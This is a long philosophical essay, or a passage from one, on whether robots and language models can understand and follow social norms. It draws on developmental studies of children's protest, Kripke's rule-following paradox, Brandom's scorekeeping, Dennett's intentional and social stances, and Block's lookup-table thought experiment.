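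Imitation would have been weaker evidence. A child who copies an action may only be doing what she has just seen, or what people usually do with such objects, without any idea that there is a right way to do it. A protest concerns someone else's action, and the control condition makes it unlikely that the child merely dislikes tipped boards. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) call the grasp of norms behind such protests "agent-neutral", since the child applies the rule to whoever is playing. Enforcement also helps norms survive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, people who adopt a norm often become motivated both to comply and to press others to comply.

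Rakoczy (2008) later extended the method to pretend play, where the rules were only implicit, and children objected when a puppet pretended to eat something that the players had agreed was soap. *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* (Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues, 2009) found that three-year-olds took account of where an action was performed when it was a mistake in one place and correct in another. The result closest to Tomasello's "we" is from a 2012 study by Schmidt and colleagues, in which three-year-olds objected to moral offences by anybody but enforced the rules of a game only on members of their own group.

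Brandl, Esken and two psychologists, Beate Priewasser and Eva Rafetseder, still doubt that protest alone shows an understanding of norms. The adult who taught the game pretends not to notice Max's mistake, so the child may be standing in for an authority. The child may also think that Max cannot do the action and needs help, or may be reacting to the mismatch between what he announced and what he did.

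To test the last possibility, Brandl and colleagues acted out a story with toy figures for 37 children aged three to five. Nearly all of them answered questions about the traffic-light rule correctly. But when a figure said it would cross the road and then crossed on red, only five children spoke up, and only one used normative language. When a figure said it would cross the road but walked across the yard instead, which broke no traffic rule, 15 spoke up and six used normative language. The story format doesn't explain why so few children objected to the crossing on red, because 15 of 32 children protested in normative terms at a miniature version of daxing.

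These results weaken the original experiment, in which Max's mistake always came with a mismatch between his words and his action, but they are less of a problem for the research as a whole. In their own survey of that research, Brandl and colleagues find no such mismatch in the experiment with two locations or in the one with groups. They also find that none of their three suspicions applies to a 2011 study by Rossano and colleagues, in which children protested when a puppet violated property rights. Rossano's team concluded that children begin to understand the normative side of ownership by about age three.

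It is also unclear how much games reveal about social norms. Chess would not exist without its rules, but people could walk across rooms before anyone thought it rude to walk between people who are talking. According to *Developing an understanding of social norms and games*, rules that define a game are not social norms, so experiments with games give limited evidence about how children come to understand social norms. Brandl and colleagues make a related point about using Searle's formula. Someone might understand what counts as daxing without grasping that players ought to do it that way, and some norms may regulate existing behaviour without giving anything a new status.

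Protest would be even harder to interpret in a robot. Engineers could program a robot to say "You shouldn't walk there" whenever somebody walked between two people talking, and nobody would take this as a sign of understanding. The children's protests were informative because the children had learned the game only minutes before, applied its rules to a newcomer, and held back when he said he wasn't playing. A robot that did all this would be harder to dismiss. Protests about a new game would be weaker evidence of understanding in a language model, because the model has learned from a vast number of human complaints about rule-breaking.

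### The reply from animals

Andrews has continued to defend the idea that animals have norms. *Naïve Normativity* argues that human social and moral thinking draw on the same capacities, and that the other great apes may be normative beings too. Andrews (2018), inspired by Bicchieri, approaches the question by examining the cognitive capacities that normative thinking requires. A blog post, also called *Naïve normativity*, suggests some possible ape norms, such as protesting against infanticide, helping others across a road and dismantling poachers' traps. It adds that an animal can act according to norms, and expect others to, without being a moral agent.

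The post also mentions orangutans that seem to treat humans as members of their own group. One of them, Supinah, copied the camp cooks by filling a stove with fuel. If apes have a sense of "us", Tomasello's requirement may not exclude them. But Supinah was imitating, and Rakoczy's experiments used protest because imitation does not show whether the imitator sees a right way to act.

The dispute remains open, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) shows. Capuchins that received cucumber while a partner received a grape for the same task became less willing to take part, and some threw the cucumber at the experimenter. They may have been protesting unfairness, or they may have been disappointed by how the experimenter treated them, regardless of what the partner received. On the second reading, they have no sense of fairness but may still have expectations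 about how others should treat them.

Even if Andrews is right, the case for robots gains only a little support. Norm-sensitive apes would show that an agent can have a basic grasp of norms without a full theory of mind, and perhaps without shared intentions. That would undermine the stronger version of premise 2 but not the original, because an ape's expectations are states of its own. According to the encyclopedia's entry, participants in the debate generally assume that behaviour needs the right psychology behind it, and that a "mindless automaton" could not be a moral creature. Those who argue that animals have norms can therefore still deny that robots do.

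### What a joint commitment would take

A more direct test of the stronger premise is to ask what it would take for a person and a robot to become a "we". *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) describes an important philosophical tradition which holds that people can act jointly only if they can commit to joint goals and shared plans. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert gives the example of two people out for a walk together. Each ought to keep to a pace the other can manage, and each may reproach the other for suddenly veering off into the woods.

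A museum robot called Rackham agreed with visitors to guide them through an exhibition, checked that they were following, waited for them and adjusted its speed. Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, use Rackham to illustrate mutual support between people and robots. But in the strict sense they take from philosophy, a commitment exists when one agent has assured another that it will do something, the other has acknowledged this, and both know that this has happened. The first agent then has an obligation to the second.

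Many people would say that a robot cannot be under an obligation. Commitments help people resist tempting alternatives, but a robot does whatever its program values most. If Rackham's program values finishing the tour above everything else, it has no temptation to resist. If engineers program it to value whatever it has agreed to do, it seems to keep its word because of the program, not the agreement. The second half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a person brought up to keep promises also has a disposition instilled by others, and we don't usually conclude that the promise played no part in what she did. Michael and Salice avoid this dispute, which soon leads to the question of whether humans have free will, and leave open whether robots can really commit themselves.

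Michael and Salice look instead at the "sense of commitment", which can arise without any promise. Two factory workers, Polly and Pam, have smoked together in every afternoon break for years. If Polly doesn't turn up one day, she will probably feel that she owes Pam an explanation. In general, when one agent's goal depends on a second agent's contribution, the second feels committed to the extent that it is motivated by the belief that the first expects this contribution. Michael and Salice think that robots could have a version of this. For example, engineers could give a robot an internal state that, like guilt, makes breaking agreements less attractive.

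In their definition for robots, however, the robot "registers" that a person expects something, whereas a human "believes" it. Premise 2 is largely about this difference. A robot that registered the talkers' expectations and turned aside because of them would come closer to following the norm than one with a fixed penalty. Premise 3 is meant to answer whether registering amounts to a belief of the robot's own.

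*Joint Commitments and Group Identification in Human-Robot Interaction* (Salice and Michael, 2017) describes joint commitments as commitments that several agents hold towards a shared goal. These presuppose a group, so people would also have to identify with a group that included the robot. A very capable robot might fail this condition because nobody was willing to include it, while a very simple one might appear to meet it because people readily treat things as partners. Michael and Salice give the example of Frank, who gets angry with his phone when its battery runs out, as if it had betrayed him. People's feelings therefore can't show that the robot shares their intention.

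Schleidgen and Friedrich (2022), in *Joint Interaction and Mutual Understanding in Social Robotics*, start from the common view that joint interaction requires sufficient mutual understanding. They ask whether it is enough for people to ascribe understanding to the robot, or for the robot to simulate it. They examine technical methods for making robots easier to understand and people's tendency to see human qualities in machines.

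Better signals from the robot and a readiness to see it as human can both help people understand the robot, but mutual understanding also requires the robot to understand people. Suppose the two talkers notice the robot waiting, understand (or think they understand) that it wants to pass, and step back to let it through. For the understanding to be mutual, the robot must take their step as an offer. If it registers only that some floor has become free, it will cross the room just as well, but it will not have recognized the talkers' friendly gesture.

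### What robots could still do

Brandl and Esken's argument supports their conclusion that the robots of 2017 gave little reason to think they grasped what people expected of them, let alone shared in those expectations. Engineers have since continued to work on the problem, for example in *Towards a system that allows robots to use commitments in joint action* (Repiso, Sarthou and Clodic, 2023), and other researchers have given mindreading tests to language models. A robot that used commitments well, or a model that passed such tests, would not share an intention with anyone just by doing so, but either would be a reason to look at the evidence again.

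To show that robots can never understand norms, a critic would have to show that nothing built and programmed can share an intention. Searle's formula doesn't show this, because it describes what a group has to accept for a banknote to be money and leaves open what its members are made of. Searle would deny that a robot running a program could be a member, but he would base this on the Chinese room argument, which returns us to premise 3. Tomasello's theory describes how human beings come to have norms, and a machine might come to understand them in another way.

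A community may need shared intentions to have norms, but it isn't clear that everyone who follows those norms must share the intentions. A visitor on her first day in the building may walk round the two talkers because she has seen that people there expect it, even if she doesn't yet think of herself and them as "we". She still meets Bicchieri's conditions, because none of them requires a joint attitude.

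The visitor also differs from present robots in that, if she cuts between the talkers by mistake, they can reproach her and she can apologise or explain herself. Gilbert's walkers have the same standing towards each other. For philosophers such as Robert Brandom, who understands commitments in terms of what people may hold one another to, this standing matters more than whether anyone has a special kind of "we" attitude.

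## Whether following a rule takes answering for mistakes

Premise 1 is that following a norm requires understanding it. Philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein accept this. They think a visitor who walks round the two talkers understands the rule because she can take part in a practice in which people correct each other and answer for their mistakes. They reject the natural view that she understands it by having something in her mind that specifies what the rule requires. Their case begins with a puzzle about how a rule can require anything at all.

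### Interpreting a rule

Suppose a notice in an office reads "Do not walk between people who are talking." A newcomer might wonder whether it covers two people talking on their phones, or two people shouting to each other across the room. A second notice could explain the first, but she could also take its words in different ways. If grasping a rule always meant interpreting it, she would need an interpretation of the interpretation, and so on without end.

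Under a strange enough interpretation, any path across the room would also agree with the notice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes the paradox from section 201 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that "no course of action could be determined by a rule". If every path can agree with the rule, every path can also conflict with it, so it makes no sense to call any of them a mistake.

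Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and that it shows in what people call obeying or breaking the rule. If understanding a norm, in premise 1, meant having an interpretation of it, the premise would imply that nobody, human or machine, follows norms.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke restated the puzzle in 1982 with an example from arithmetic. A woman has never added a number as large as 57. A teacher asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant "quus":

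- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Her earlier answers fit both functions. For example, 56 and 56 make 112 by either. They first differ on the new sum, which is 125 by "plus" and 5 by "quus". The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what makes it true that she meant plus.

Her past behaviour can't settle this, even if she remembers all of it perfectly. She might say that she learned a general method of putting two heaps together and counting the result. The sceptic can continue the regress of interpretations and reply that by "count" she meant "quount". Quounting is the same as counting unless the heap was made by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more things. In that case the answer is 5.

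A more promising answer is that she meant plus because she was disposed to say 125 if anyone asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains why many philosophers reject this answer. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. A version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers therefore fits all the dispositions she has. Simon Blackburn objected that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though nobody could get it there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would be the same sort of object on Alpha Centauri, whereas the woman would need a brain the size of the universe to do the sums.

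Explaining meaning by dispositions also rules out systematic error. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so he says that 19 + 19 is 28. If his dispositions determine what he means by "plus", he means a function for which 28 is correct, and he has made no mistake. More generally, a disposition is a fact about what someone will say, whereas meaning addition by "plus" has consequences for what they ought to say.

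Kripke argued that an adding machine is finite and can break down, and that its parts don't determine which of its outputs are faults. If it prints 5 for 68 + 57, people call this a malfunction because they know what the designer intended, but the sceptic can also ask what determines the designer's intention.

David Lewis thought the woman means plus because adding is more natural than "quadding", which treats some numbers differently for no reason. Engineers similarly expect a neural network to learn the simpler of two rules that fit its training data. Lewis's critics answer that people know what they mean without comparing hypotheses for simplicity.

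### Two rules for the robot

The same puzzle arises for the robot that learned to go round conversations by crossing thousands of busy rooms. Suppose no group in its training had more than five people. Its training then fits both the rule "go round people who are talking" and the rule "go round up to five people who are talking, and straight through any larger group". If the robot later drives through a group of seven people talking, it breaks the first rule but complies with the second.

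The robot's earlier trips don't show which rule it was following. The engineers could examine the network and discover that the robot would drive through any group of seven, but this is a fact about its dispositions, like Smith's habit of not carrying. They would call the trip a fault because they wanted the robot to go round every group. In that case the standard comes from the engineers, who, like the robot, have seen only a limited number of conversations.

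The same problem applies to people. A woman who has always worked in small offices may never have come across more than five people talking together, so her past conduct also fits both rules. A critic can therefore use the puzzle against robots only if people have some answer to the sceptic that robots lack.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to language models. They found that models added numbers almost perfectly up to the lengths in their training, but accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. They also examined six remedies from earlier research. Many extended the range, some considerably, but none removed the collapse. They argue that a model that had learned the rule would get worse only gradually, as people do when they lose track of a long sum.

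These results are good evidence that the models in the experiment had not learned to add in general, but Kripke's sceptic would raise the same question about a model that never made a mistake. A model that passed long sums to a calculator would avoid the collapse, but its answers would still fit some version of quus. Barman and colleagues accept that no set of correct answers can show that a model has grasped a rule. They propose testing whether models can form abstractions, for example by asking a model to state the general function behind a school maths problem and then apply it to a variant with a different story and different numbers. This test reveals more about how a model generalises than a total score does, but it is also finite.

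### Correction by other people

Kripke's own solution, which he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, is to consider how other people judge the woman's answers instead of looking for a fact about her alone. They say that she means plus if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her wrong answers look like slips in a familiar procedure. They would not say this of someone who answered 5. Someone entirely alone has no one to check her answers, so she can't distinguish between following a rule and only thinking that she is.

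This solution has two difficulties when applied to arithmetic. A community has also done only a finite number of sums, so the sceptic can ask whether all its members mean quus by "plus". Besides, 68 plus 57 would be 125 even if everybody said 5. Both difficulties are less serious for social norms, which depend on what people prefer and expect of each other. If the guests at the leaving party glare at the robot, their reaction helps make it true that the norm covers groups of seven. If nobody had any attitude to such a case, there might be no correct answer yet.

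Barman and colleagues point out that people hold a speaker to a rule through a continuing practice, whereas a test only checks a model against a fixed record of past judgements. A robot that works in an office is closer to the speaker's position, as long as people's objections can change what it does.

Other philosophers think Kripke's sceptic asks the wrong question. John McDowell argues that the paradox arises only if understanding is a kind of interpretation. Alexander Miller adds that someone trained in a custom applies its rules directly. On this view, training is no obstacle to following a rule, since people also learn to follow rules through training. But Miller thinks nobody can explain "training" and "custom" in terms that don't already involve meaning, so an engineer can't use his account to work out what kind of training would be enough.

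Hannah Ginsborg requires less. On her account, a speaker means something by a word if they are disposed to use it in certain ways and take these uses to be appropriate, even if they have no rule in mind. If the same holds for norms, premise 1 is true only in a weak sense, since the robot would have to take its detour to be appropriate but would not need a conception of the norm. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a pattern of responses that someone finds appropriate may fit more than one rule.

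### Triangulation

Donald Davidson thought that two people were enough to create a standard of correctness. In what he called "triangulation", two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses. For example, a new employee heads for the gap between the two talkers, and a colleague who sees the same gap shakes his head. Davidson thought triangulation helps to determine what a response is about, because the object is where the two lines of response meet. He thought it also gives each creature the idea that it might be wrong, since the other may respond differently.

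Claudine Verheggen has developed this into an argument that nobody could have a language or thoughts without having communicated with another person about a shared world. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* questions whether triangulation fixes what thoughts are about, and whether a creature needs language to have the concept of objectivity.

In *The Post-Turing Condition*, Jelinek, Glauner and colleagues (2026) use a related idea from the philosopher Markus Gabriel. They argue that meaning arises when several subjects attend to the same object and can go on disagreeing about it, and that language models take no part in this. They expect future machines with sensors to compare their views of an object, which they call "synthetic triangulation". They think this would coordinate the machines' behaviour without producing meaning in the full sense.

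Triangulation gives the robot an advantage over a text-only chatbot. The robot can respond to the same gap as the talkers and to how they treat that gap. However, it would also have to take a talker's frown as disagreement about where it may go. If a frown only raises the penalty for entering a piece of floor, the robot has learned from the talker without recognising that it might have been wrong.

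### Brandom's scorekeeping

Robert Brandom gives a more detailed account of what recognising a mistake involves. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), he says that people who make a claim commit themselves to something, and others can always ask whether they are entitled to that commitment. *Articulating Reasons* adds that the speaker authorises others to use the claim in their own reasoning and takes responsibility for justifying it. If a colleague says that the meeting is over, she is committed to the room being free. Having just left the meeting would entitle her to the claim, while the sound of people still voting would count against it.

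In what Brandom calls "scorekeeping", each participant keeps a record of what everyone, including herself, is committed and entitled to, and updates it as people speak. He credits Kant with the idea that people are responsible in this way for their actions as well as their judgements, so walking between people who are talking also affects the record.

To show what scorekeeping adds, Brandom imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they can't be green all over. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as she could from a photocell, but she isn't taking the parrot's word for it. The same is true of a thermostat that responds to the cold.

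Brandom makes the same point with a wand that lights up when it points at something "grivey". Doorknobs and cats are grivey, but dogs and window shades are not. Someone with the wand could sort things perfectly with no idea what she had learned about them, because nothing follows from a thing's being grivey.

The robot's "conversation" state resembles the light on the wand if it only turns the wheels. To use the concept of a conversation, the robot would need to draw conclusions from it, such as that the two people will probably stop soon or would mind an interruption. Language models draw such conclusions easily, which sets them apart from the parrot. Whether a model is committed to anything it says remains in dispute.

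In *La agencia intencional no humana a la luz de razones*, Crelier (2026) criticises Brandom for restricting intentional agency to creatures with language, and uses evidence about animals to argue for a more continuous picture with several kinds of agency. If this is right, failing Brandom's test doesn't make the robot a mere automaton, though it would still lack the kind of agency that involves giving reasons.

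### A robot that makes an excuse

Suppose the robot can talk and drives between two colleagues, Amira and Jonas. Jonas complains that it has interrupted them. The robot apologises and says it thought they had finished. A person who said this would be committed to the claims that she had seen some sign that the conversation was over and that she would otherwise have gone round. Jonas replies that he was in the middle of a sentence. The excuse now needs support, so the robot adds that Amira had turned towards the door. Amira says she was only reaching for her coat. A person should now give up the excuse and remember that reaching for a coat does not end a conversation.

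The robot's apology would be like the parrot's squawk if engineers had simply programmed the robot to apologise whenever somebody raised their voice. If its records showed that it had classified the pair as talking all along, the robot would not be entitled to its excuse and should withdraw it. Its words must also affect its driving. A speech program's promise to be more careful does not bind the robot if a separate route planner keeps driving it between people who are talking. Finally, the robot should keep score on others. If Jonas agrees to move out of the doorway and forgets, the robot should be able to remind him, and it should recognise when another robot makes the same mistake it has just admitted.

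Engineers could build all of this, and researchers can test parts of it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), for example, proposes a measure of whether a model accepts what follows from its claims. A model that asserts that Paris is the capital of France should not then deny that Paris is in France.

But on Brandom's view, such abilities may not be enough, because commitments exist only where people treat each other as committed. Much would depend on whether Jonas accepted the robot's promises and trusted it less when it broke them. Parents treat a toddler's "sorry" as an apology before she fully understands it, and this helps her learn to apologise. If Jonas took every complaint straight to the manufacturer, the robot would never have the chance to answer for its mistakes.

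### The dispute over language models

Recent work applies these ideas to language models and reaches opposite conclusions. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, uses Brandom's theory to argue that an AI system can be a rational agent if it can play "the game of giving and asking for reasons". The complexity of its neural network does not rule this out.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also draws on Brandom but concludes that everything normative in a conversation with a language model comes from the people. They judge whether an answer is correct and are accountable for it, and it counts as a reason only if they accept it as one. Fenoglio argues that a better model would not change this, because being committed depends on having a position in a practice in which one can be challenged and sanctioned, and bears the consequences of losing other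 people's trust. In Fenoglio's view, no behaviour can prove that a system has this position.

Both views have some basis in Brandom, who describes what a participant must be able to do but also makes its commitments depend on how others treat it. Fenoglio is right that fluent behaviour alone does not create standing. But if standing depends on social arrangements, those arrangements could change, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might give machines standing. The argument therefore supports a conclusion about today's models, not about every system produced by programming or training.

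Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, follow Brandom in treating assertion as an action that requires a responsible agent. Because they do not regard machines as responsible, they conclude that machines cannot give testimony. On this view, Jonas could rely on the robot's report that a corridor was empty as he relies on a fuel gauge, but he could not take its word for it. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes a practical result of missing accountability. When a text states a claim more strongly than its grounds allow, readers reason from it, and nobody may ever answer for the error.

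Reto Gubelmann has argued that training on human feedback brings language models into a practice with norms. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) replies that people use the models within their practices, which doesn't make the models participants, and that a model can't treat a reward as a reason or consider whether to accept it. This is a good objection to Gubelmann's example, since the training changes the model's internal connections without offering it any argument. The objection is weaker against correction in conversation, where a user can state a reason and the model can dispute it.

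*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* also holds that making commitments presupposes conscious agency. Brandom's theory does not obviously support this. In *Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, he says that the parrot and a genuine observer differ as sentience (feeling) differs from sapience (the use of concepts). The parrot lacks sapience even though it is sentient.

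Machines might also develop a practice of their own. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports that agents trained only by rewards for success in a shared task came to use certain tokens consistently to signal their own states. The paper argues that their signalling meets Wittgenstein's criteria for a "language game", an activity in which words get their meaning from their use. The experiment shows that regular, publicly checkable use can arise without instruction. But when the agents fail a task, they only lose reward, and none of them can tell another that it has misused a token. On Fenoglio's account, conventions among models count as norms only if people take them up.

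### Caring about getting it right

John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn", and he thought this lack was more basic than lacking a place in the practice. *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, a book review in Philosophy Now, explains that Smith develops this idea by distinguishing "reckoning", the kind of calculation that computers do very well, from "judgement", which requires having something at stake in the result. A program that has learned to recognise cats from millions of photographs is still only reckoning, because it makes no difference to the program whether the animal is a cat.

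For Smith, caring about the truth means holding one's representations answerable to the world. Suppose the robot's camera shows an empty room, but the robot hears voices and sees somebody jump back. A robot that only reckons might continue until the camera detected an obstacle. An agent that cared about not disturbing people would suspect the camera was wrong and stop to check.

Engineers could also make the robot stop and check. Smith's supporters then have to say whether a robot with enough of this behaviour would care, or whether caring also requires feelings or a life that can go badly. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) holds that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for their listeners, who owe them respect in return. Almotahari denies that language models are owed this respect.

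However, caring seems too demanding a condition for following a social norm. A bored employee who doesn't care whether he disturbs the two people talking may walk around them only because he knows that they expect it and would frown if he didn't. He still meets Bicchieri's conditions. Haugeland's point is more convincing about a practice as a whole. If nobody ever cared about interruptions, nobody would object to them, and the norm would disappear.

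### Expectations without commitments

Laitinen (2016), in *Robots and Human Sociality*, separates the norms people apply to robots from the question of whether robots can make commitments. People expect certain conduct of each other, and these expectations shape how they experience social life. Laitinen argues that people can have genuine normative expectations of robots too, although treating a robot fully as a person would be a category mistake. Social robots belong to a new category with vague boundaries, because the division between persons and mere things is too coarse.

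Even if the robot drives between Amira and Jonas every day, they can still think it ought to go round them. Their expectation does not depend on whether the robot understands anything, so a robot can be subject to a norm it does not follow.

This is compatible with premise 1, which concerns what it takes to follow a norm. But it means real norms can govern people's side of the interaction even if the robot's behavior only matches them. Jonas would be right to complain about the interruption. If the robot could not answer for it, he would have to complain to the people who built the robot or put it to work in his office.

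## Judging social agency by what explains behaviour

Besides the right behaviour, Searle requires a biological mind, Tomasello a shared attitude and Brandom a place in a practice. Interpretationists require only that beliefs and desires explain the behaviour well. On their view, a system that meets this condition has those beliefs and desires, and no hidden fact about its internal workings could show otherwise. Premise 2 is that understanding a norm requires intentional states of one's own, and premise 3 is that a system produced by programming or training has none. Interpretationism changes what both premises amount to, because interpretationists hold that having such states is just being open to successful interpretation, for people as well as robots. Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of this view, which Donald Davidson also held.

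### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do, which Fernández Castro and colleagues illustrate with a branch, a lift and a rabbit. The physical stance relies on what the thing is made of, as when we predict that a dry branch will snap if bent. The design stance relies on what the thing is for. Someone who knows that lifts carry people between floors can guess what the numbered buttons do without knowing anything about the motor. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it would do, given what it believes and wants. On this stance, a rabbit runs from a walker because it believes the walker is a threat and wants to avoid threats.

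We can take more than one stance towards the same object. A lift engineer could predict what the lift will do from its parts alone, but this would take much more work. Dennett often used the example of a chess computer. Its opponent can't follow its calculations, so she works out the best move and expects the computer to make it.

Dennett defined an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way (quoted in List's *Can AI systems have free will?*, 2025). He had earlier made the bolder claim that such a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, describes the underlying idea as a conjecture that there is no gap between our best judgements about what someone believes and the truth. Byrne imagines an Ideal Interpreter who can discover exactly what anyone believes and desires.

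Searle would say that even this interpreter could miss whether the beliefs have original or only derived intentionality. Dennett thought there was nothing to miss. One of his examples is an American vending machine that enters a certain state when it accepts a quarter. If a worthless metal disc triggers the state, the machine has made a mistake. Suppose somebody ships the machine to Panama, where the new owner wants it to accept quarter-balboas, which have the same size and weight. The state now stands for a quarter-balboa, and the machine makes a mistake if an American quarter triggers it, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett concluded that there is no fact about what the state means beyond the job it does in its surroundings.

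The meaning of the robot's "conversation" state could change in the same way. If a department store bought the robot to steer round pairs of mannequins, a response that used to be a mistake would become correct.

Dennett answered the claim that human thoughts have their meaning regardless of how anyone uses them by arguing that human brain states owe their functions to natural selection. Human beings also consist of parts that understand nothing. List quotes Dennett's remark that "We are each made of mindless robots and nothing else". A critic can still point out that natural selection, unlike an engineer, has no thoughts to pass on, but must then explain why this difference in the origin of intentionality affects whether someone understands a norm now.

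Dennett can therefore accept premise 2 as it stands, because a system we can interpret well enough has intentional states of its own. He has to reject premise 3, because how well beliefs and desires explain a system's behaviour doesn't depend on how the system came to behave that way.

### The social stance

Beliefs and desires alone explain some behaviour badly. Fernández Castro and colleagues describe a tired-looking man who hurries towards an office early in the morning and then stops at a red light, as everyone else does. A desire to get there quickly doesn't explain why he stops. It is much simpler to say that his job requires him to be there at eight and that people stop at red lights because that is the rule than to suppose that they all enjoy looking at red lights. This explanation uses the social stance, which adds norms, roles and institutions to beliefs and desires.

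Fernández Castro and colleagues count an agent as social if referring to these things consistently helps us explain and predict what it does. They want the category to include people, social animals and some robots, so they don't require language, moral responsibility or shared intentionality. They set five requirements, which they think are roughly enough for minimal social agency.

| Requirement | What the agent must do | What would count in the robot's case |
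|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Behave in ways that beliefs, desires and intentions make sense of | It heads for the exit as if it wanted to leave and believed the door was open |
| Sensitivity to other agents | Tell agents from objects and behave differently around them | It gives two people more room than two pillars |
| Tendency to interact | Seek contact with others and show interest in what they do | It greets the two talkers, or waits to see whether they will let it pass |
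| Normative understanding | Understand its own and others' behaviour in light of what norms lead people to expect, and adjust its own | It goes round because people expect this, and it recognises when somebody else cuts through |
| Normative evaluation and regulation | Judge behaviour by norms and respond, for example by approving, blaming or giving reasons | It objects when another robot drives between the talkers, or justifies its own route |

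The detour alone meets the first requirement and perhaps the second. A robot that only crosses the room and leaves shows no tendency to interact, and a fixed penalty gives it no view of anyone else's conduct. However, several of the requirements can be met in simple ways. Unconsciously copying another agent's movements is a kind of sensitivity to that agent. Refusing to cooperate with an offender is a kind of regulation, so the robot could regulate a colleague who keeps cutting through by no longer holding doors for them.

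Fernández Castro and colleagues don't list motivation separately, but they think the last requirement depends on it. Without a motive, it would be hard to understand why a creature spent time and energy correcting others. People feel guilt and embarrassment, which depend on what others think, and they cooperate even with strangers they don't expect to meet again. A social agent must at least behave as if it were inclined to seek company, and must sometimes find company rewarding for its own sake. A robot that went to the coffee machine when it had no errand there, and stayed longer when people talked to it, would be a better candidate than one that spoke only when a task required it.

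How much this establishes depends on how literally we take the word "social". Fernández Castro and colleagues treat the stance as an instrument. They want to justify talk of "social robots" as a useful way of speaking, and they allow that human sociality may involve much more than successful interpretation. This leaves engineers free to build social robots without copying human psychology. They acknowledge that Dennett rejected this instrumental reading of his own approach.

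The instrumental version is easier to defend, but it does little to answer the interacting automaton objection. A critic can agree that talk of norms helps to predict the robot's behaviour and still maintain that the behaviour only matches the norms. To contradict the objection's conclusion, a defender of the robot needs the stronger claim that an agent really follows a norm when that norm best explains its behaviour.

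### Whether the design stance works as well

An engineer who knows about the fixed penalty can predict the detour from the robot's design without mentioning norms. A critic may argue that, since engineers build every robot for some purpose, the design stance always predicts as well as the social stance. The social stance would then be only a colourful way of describing a machine.

This is right about the robot with the fixed penalty. The social stance makes worse predictions about it. Someone who took that stance would expect the robot to start cutting through in the office where everyone else does, but it would keep making its detour. The robot therefore isn't a social agent by Fernández Castro and colleagues' own standard.

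It is harder to say this about a robot that watches how people walk, detects their frowns and adjusts its route. The engineer knows that she built it to fit in, but she can't predict from this alone what it will do in an unfamiliar building. She could run its software on thousands of camera images, or she could find out what people in that building expect of each other and predict that the robot will conform. The critic may reply that this is still the design stance, because the robot is designed to fit in. But the engineer's prediction now depends on the norm, and the two stances no longer compete.

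The existence of a lower-level explanation can't count against the robot either. With a complete neuroscience, we could presumably predict, without reference to manners, that the woman will walk round the talkers. List points out that economists, anthropologists and historians all treat the people they study as agents who make choices. If they gave this up, they would have to explain people the way scientists explain heat diffusion or the motion of the planets.

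Most people who meet the robot know little about how it works and couldn't follow its computations if they did, so treating it as though it had aims may be their only practical way of understanding it and predicting what it will do. This is a good reason for them to take the intentional stance, but it is weaker evidence about the robot itself, because it depends on what they happen not to know, and their ignorance doesn't give the robot beliefs. Users may also have an alternative. A woman who passes the robot every morning can learn that it goes round people, much as she learns that lift doors open again if she puts her hand between them. Rules of thumb like this would not be enough for a machine that can talk about anything.

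People also take the intentional stance when they gain little from it. Freire and colleagues cite research in which observers saw goals and intentions in simple patterns of movement. They conclude that people's tendency to describe a system this way is no evidence that it has intentionality. An interpretationist can agree, because interpretationists judge such a description by how well it predicts behaviour. Observers may say that a triangle wants to catch the circle it seems to chase across a screen, but this description predicts almost nothing beyond the next few seconds.

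List thinks many people will still find Dennett's definition too "interpretivist", because it seems to make agency depend on the observer. List proposes asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. On this approach, the user's ignorance is no longer a reason to regard the robot as an agent.

### Block's lookup table

A thought experiment in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) presents a more serious difficulty. Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one of them always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might choose those that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. A machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. When the person replies, the machine looks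 for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block therefore concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

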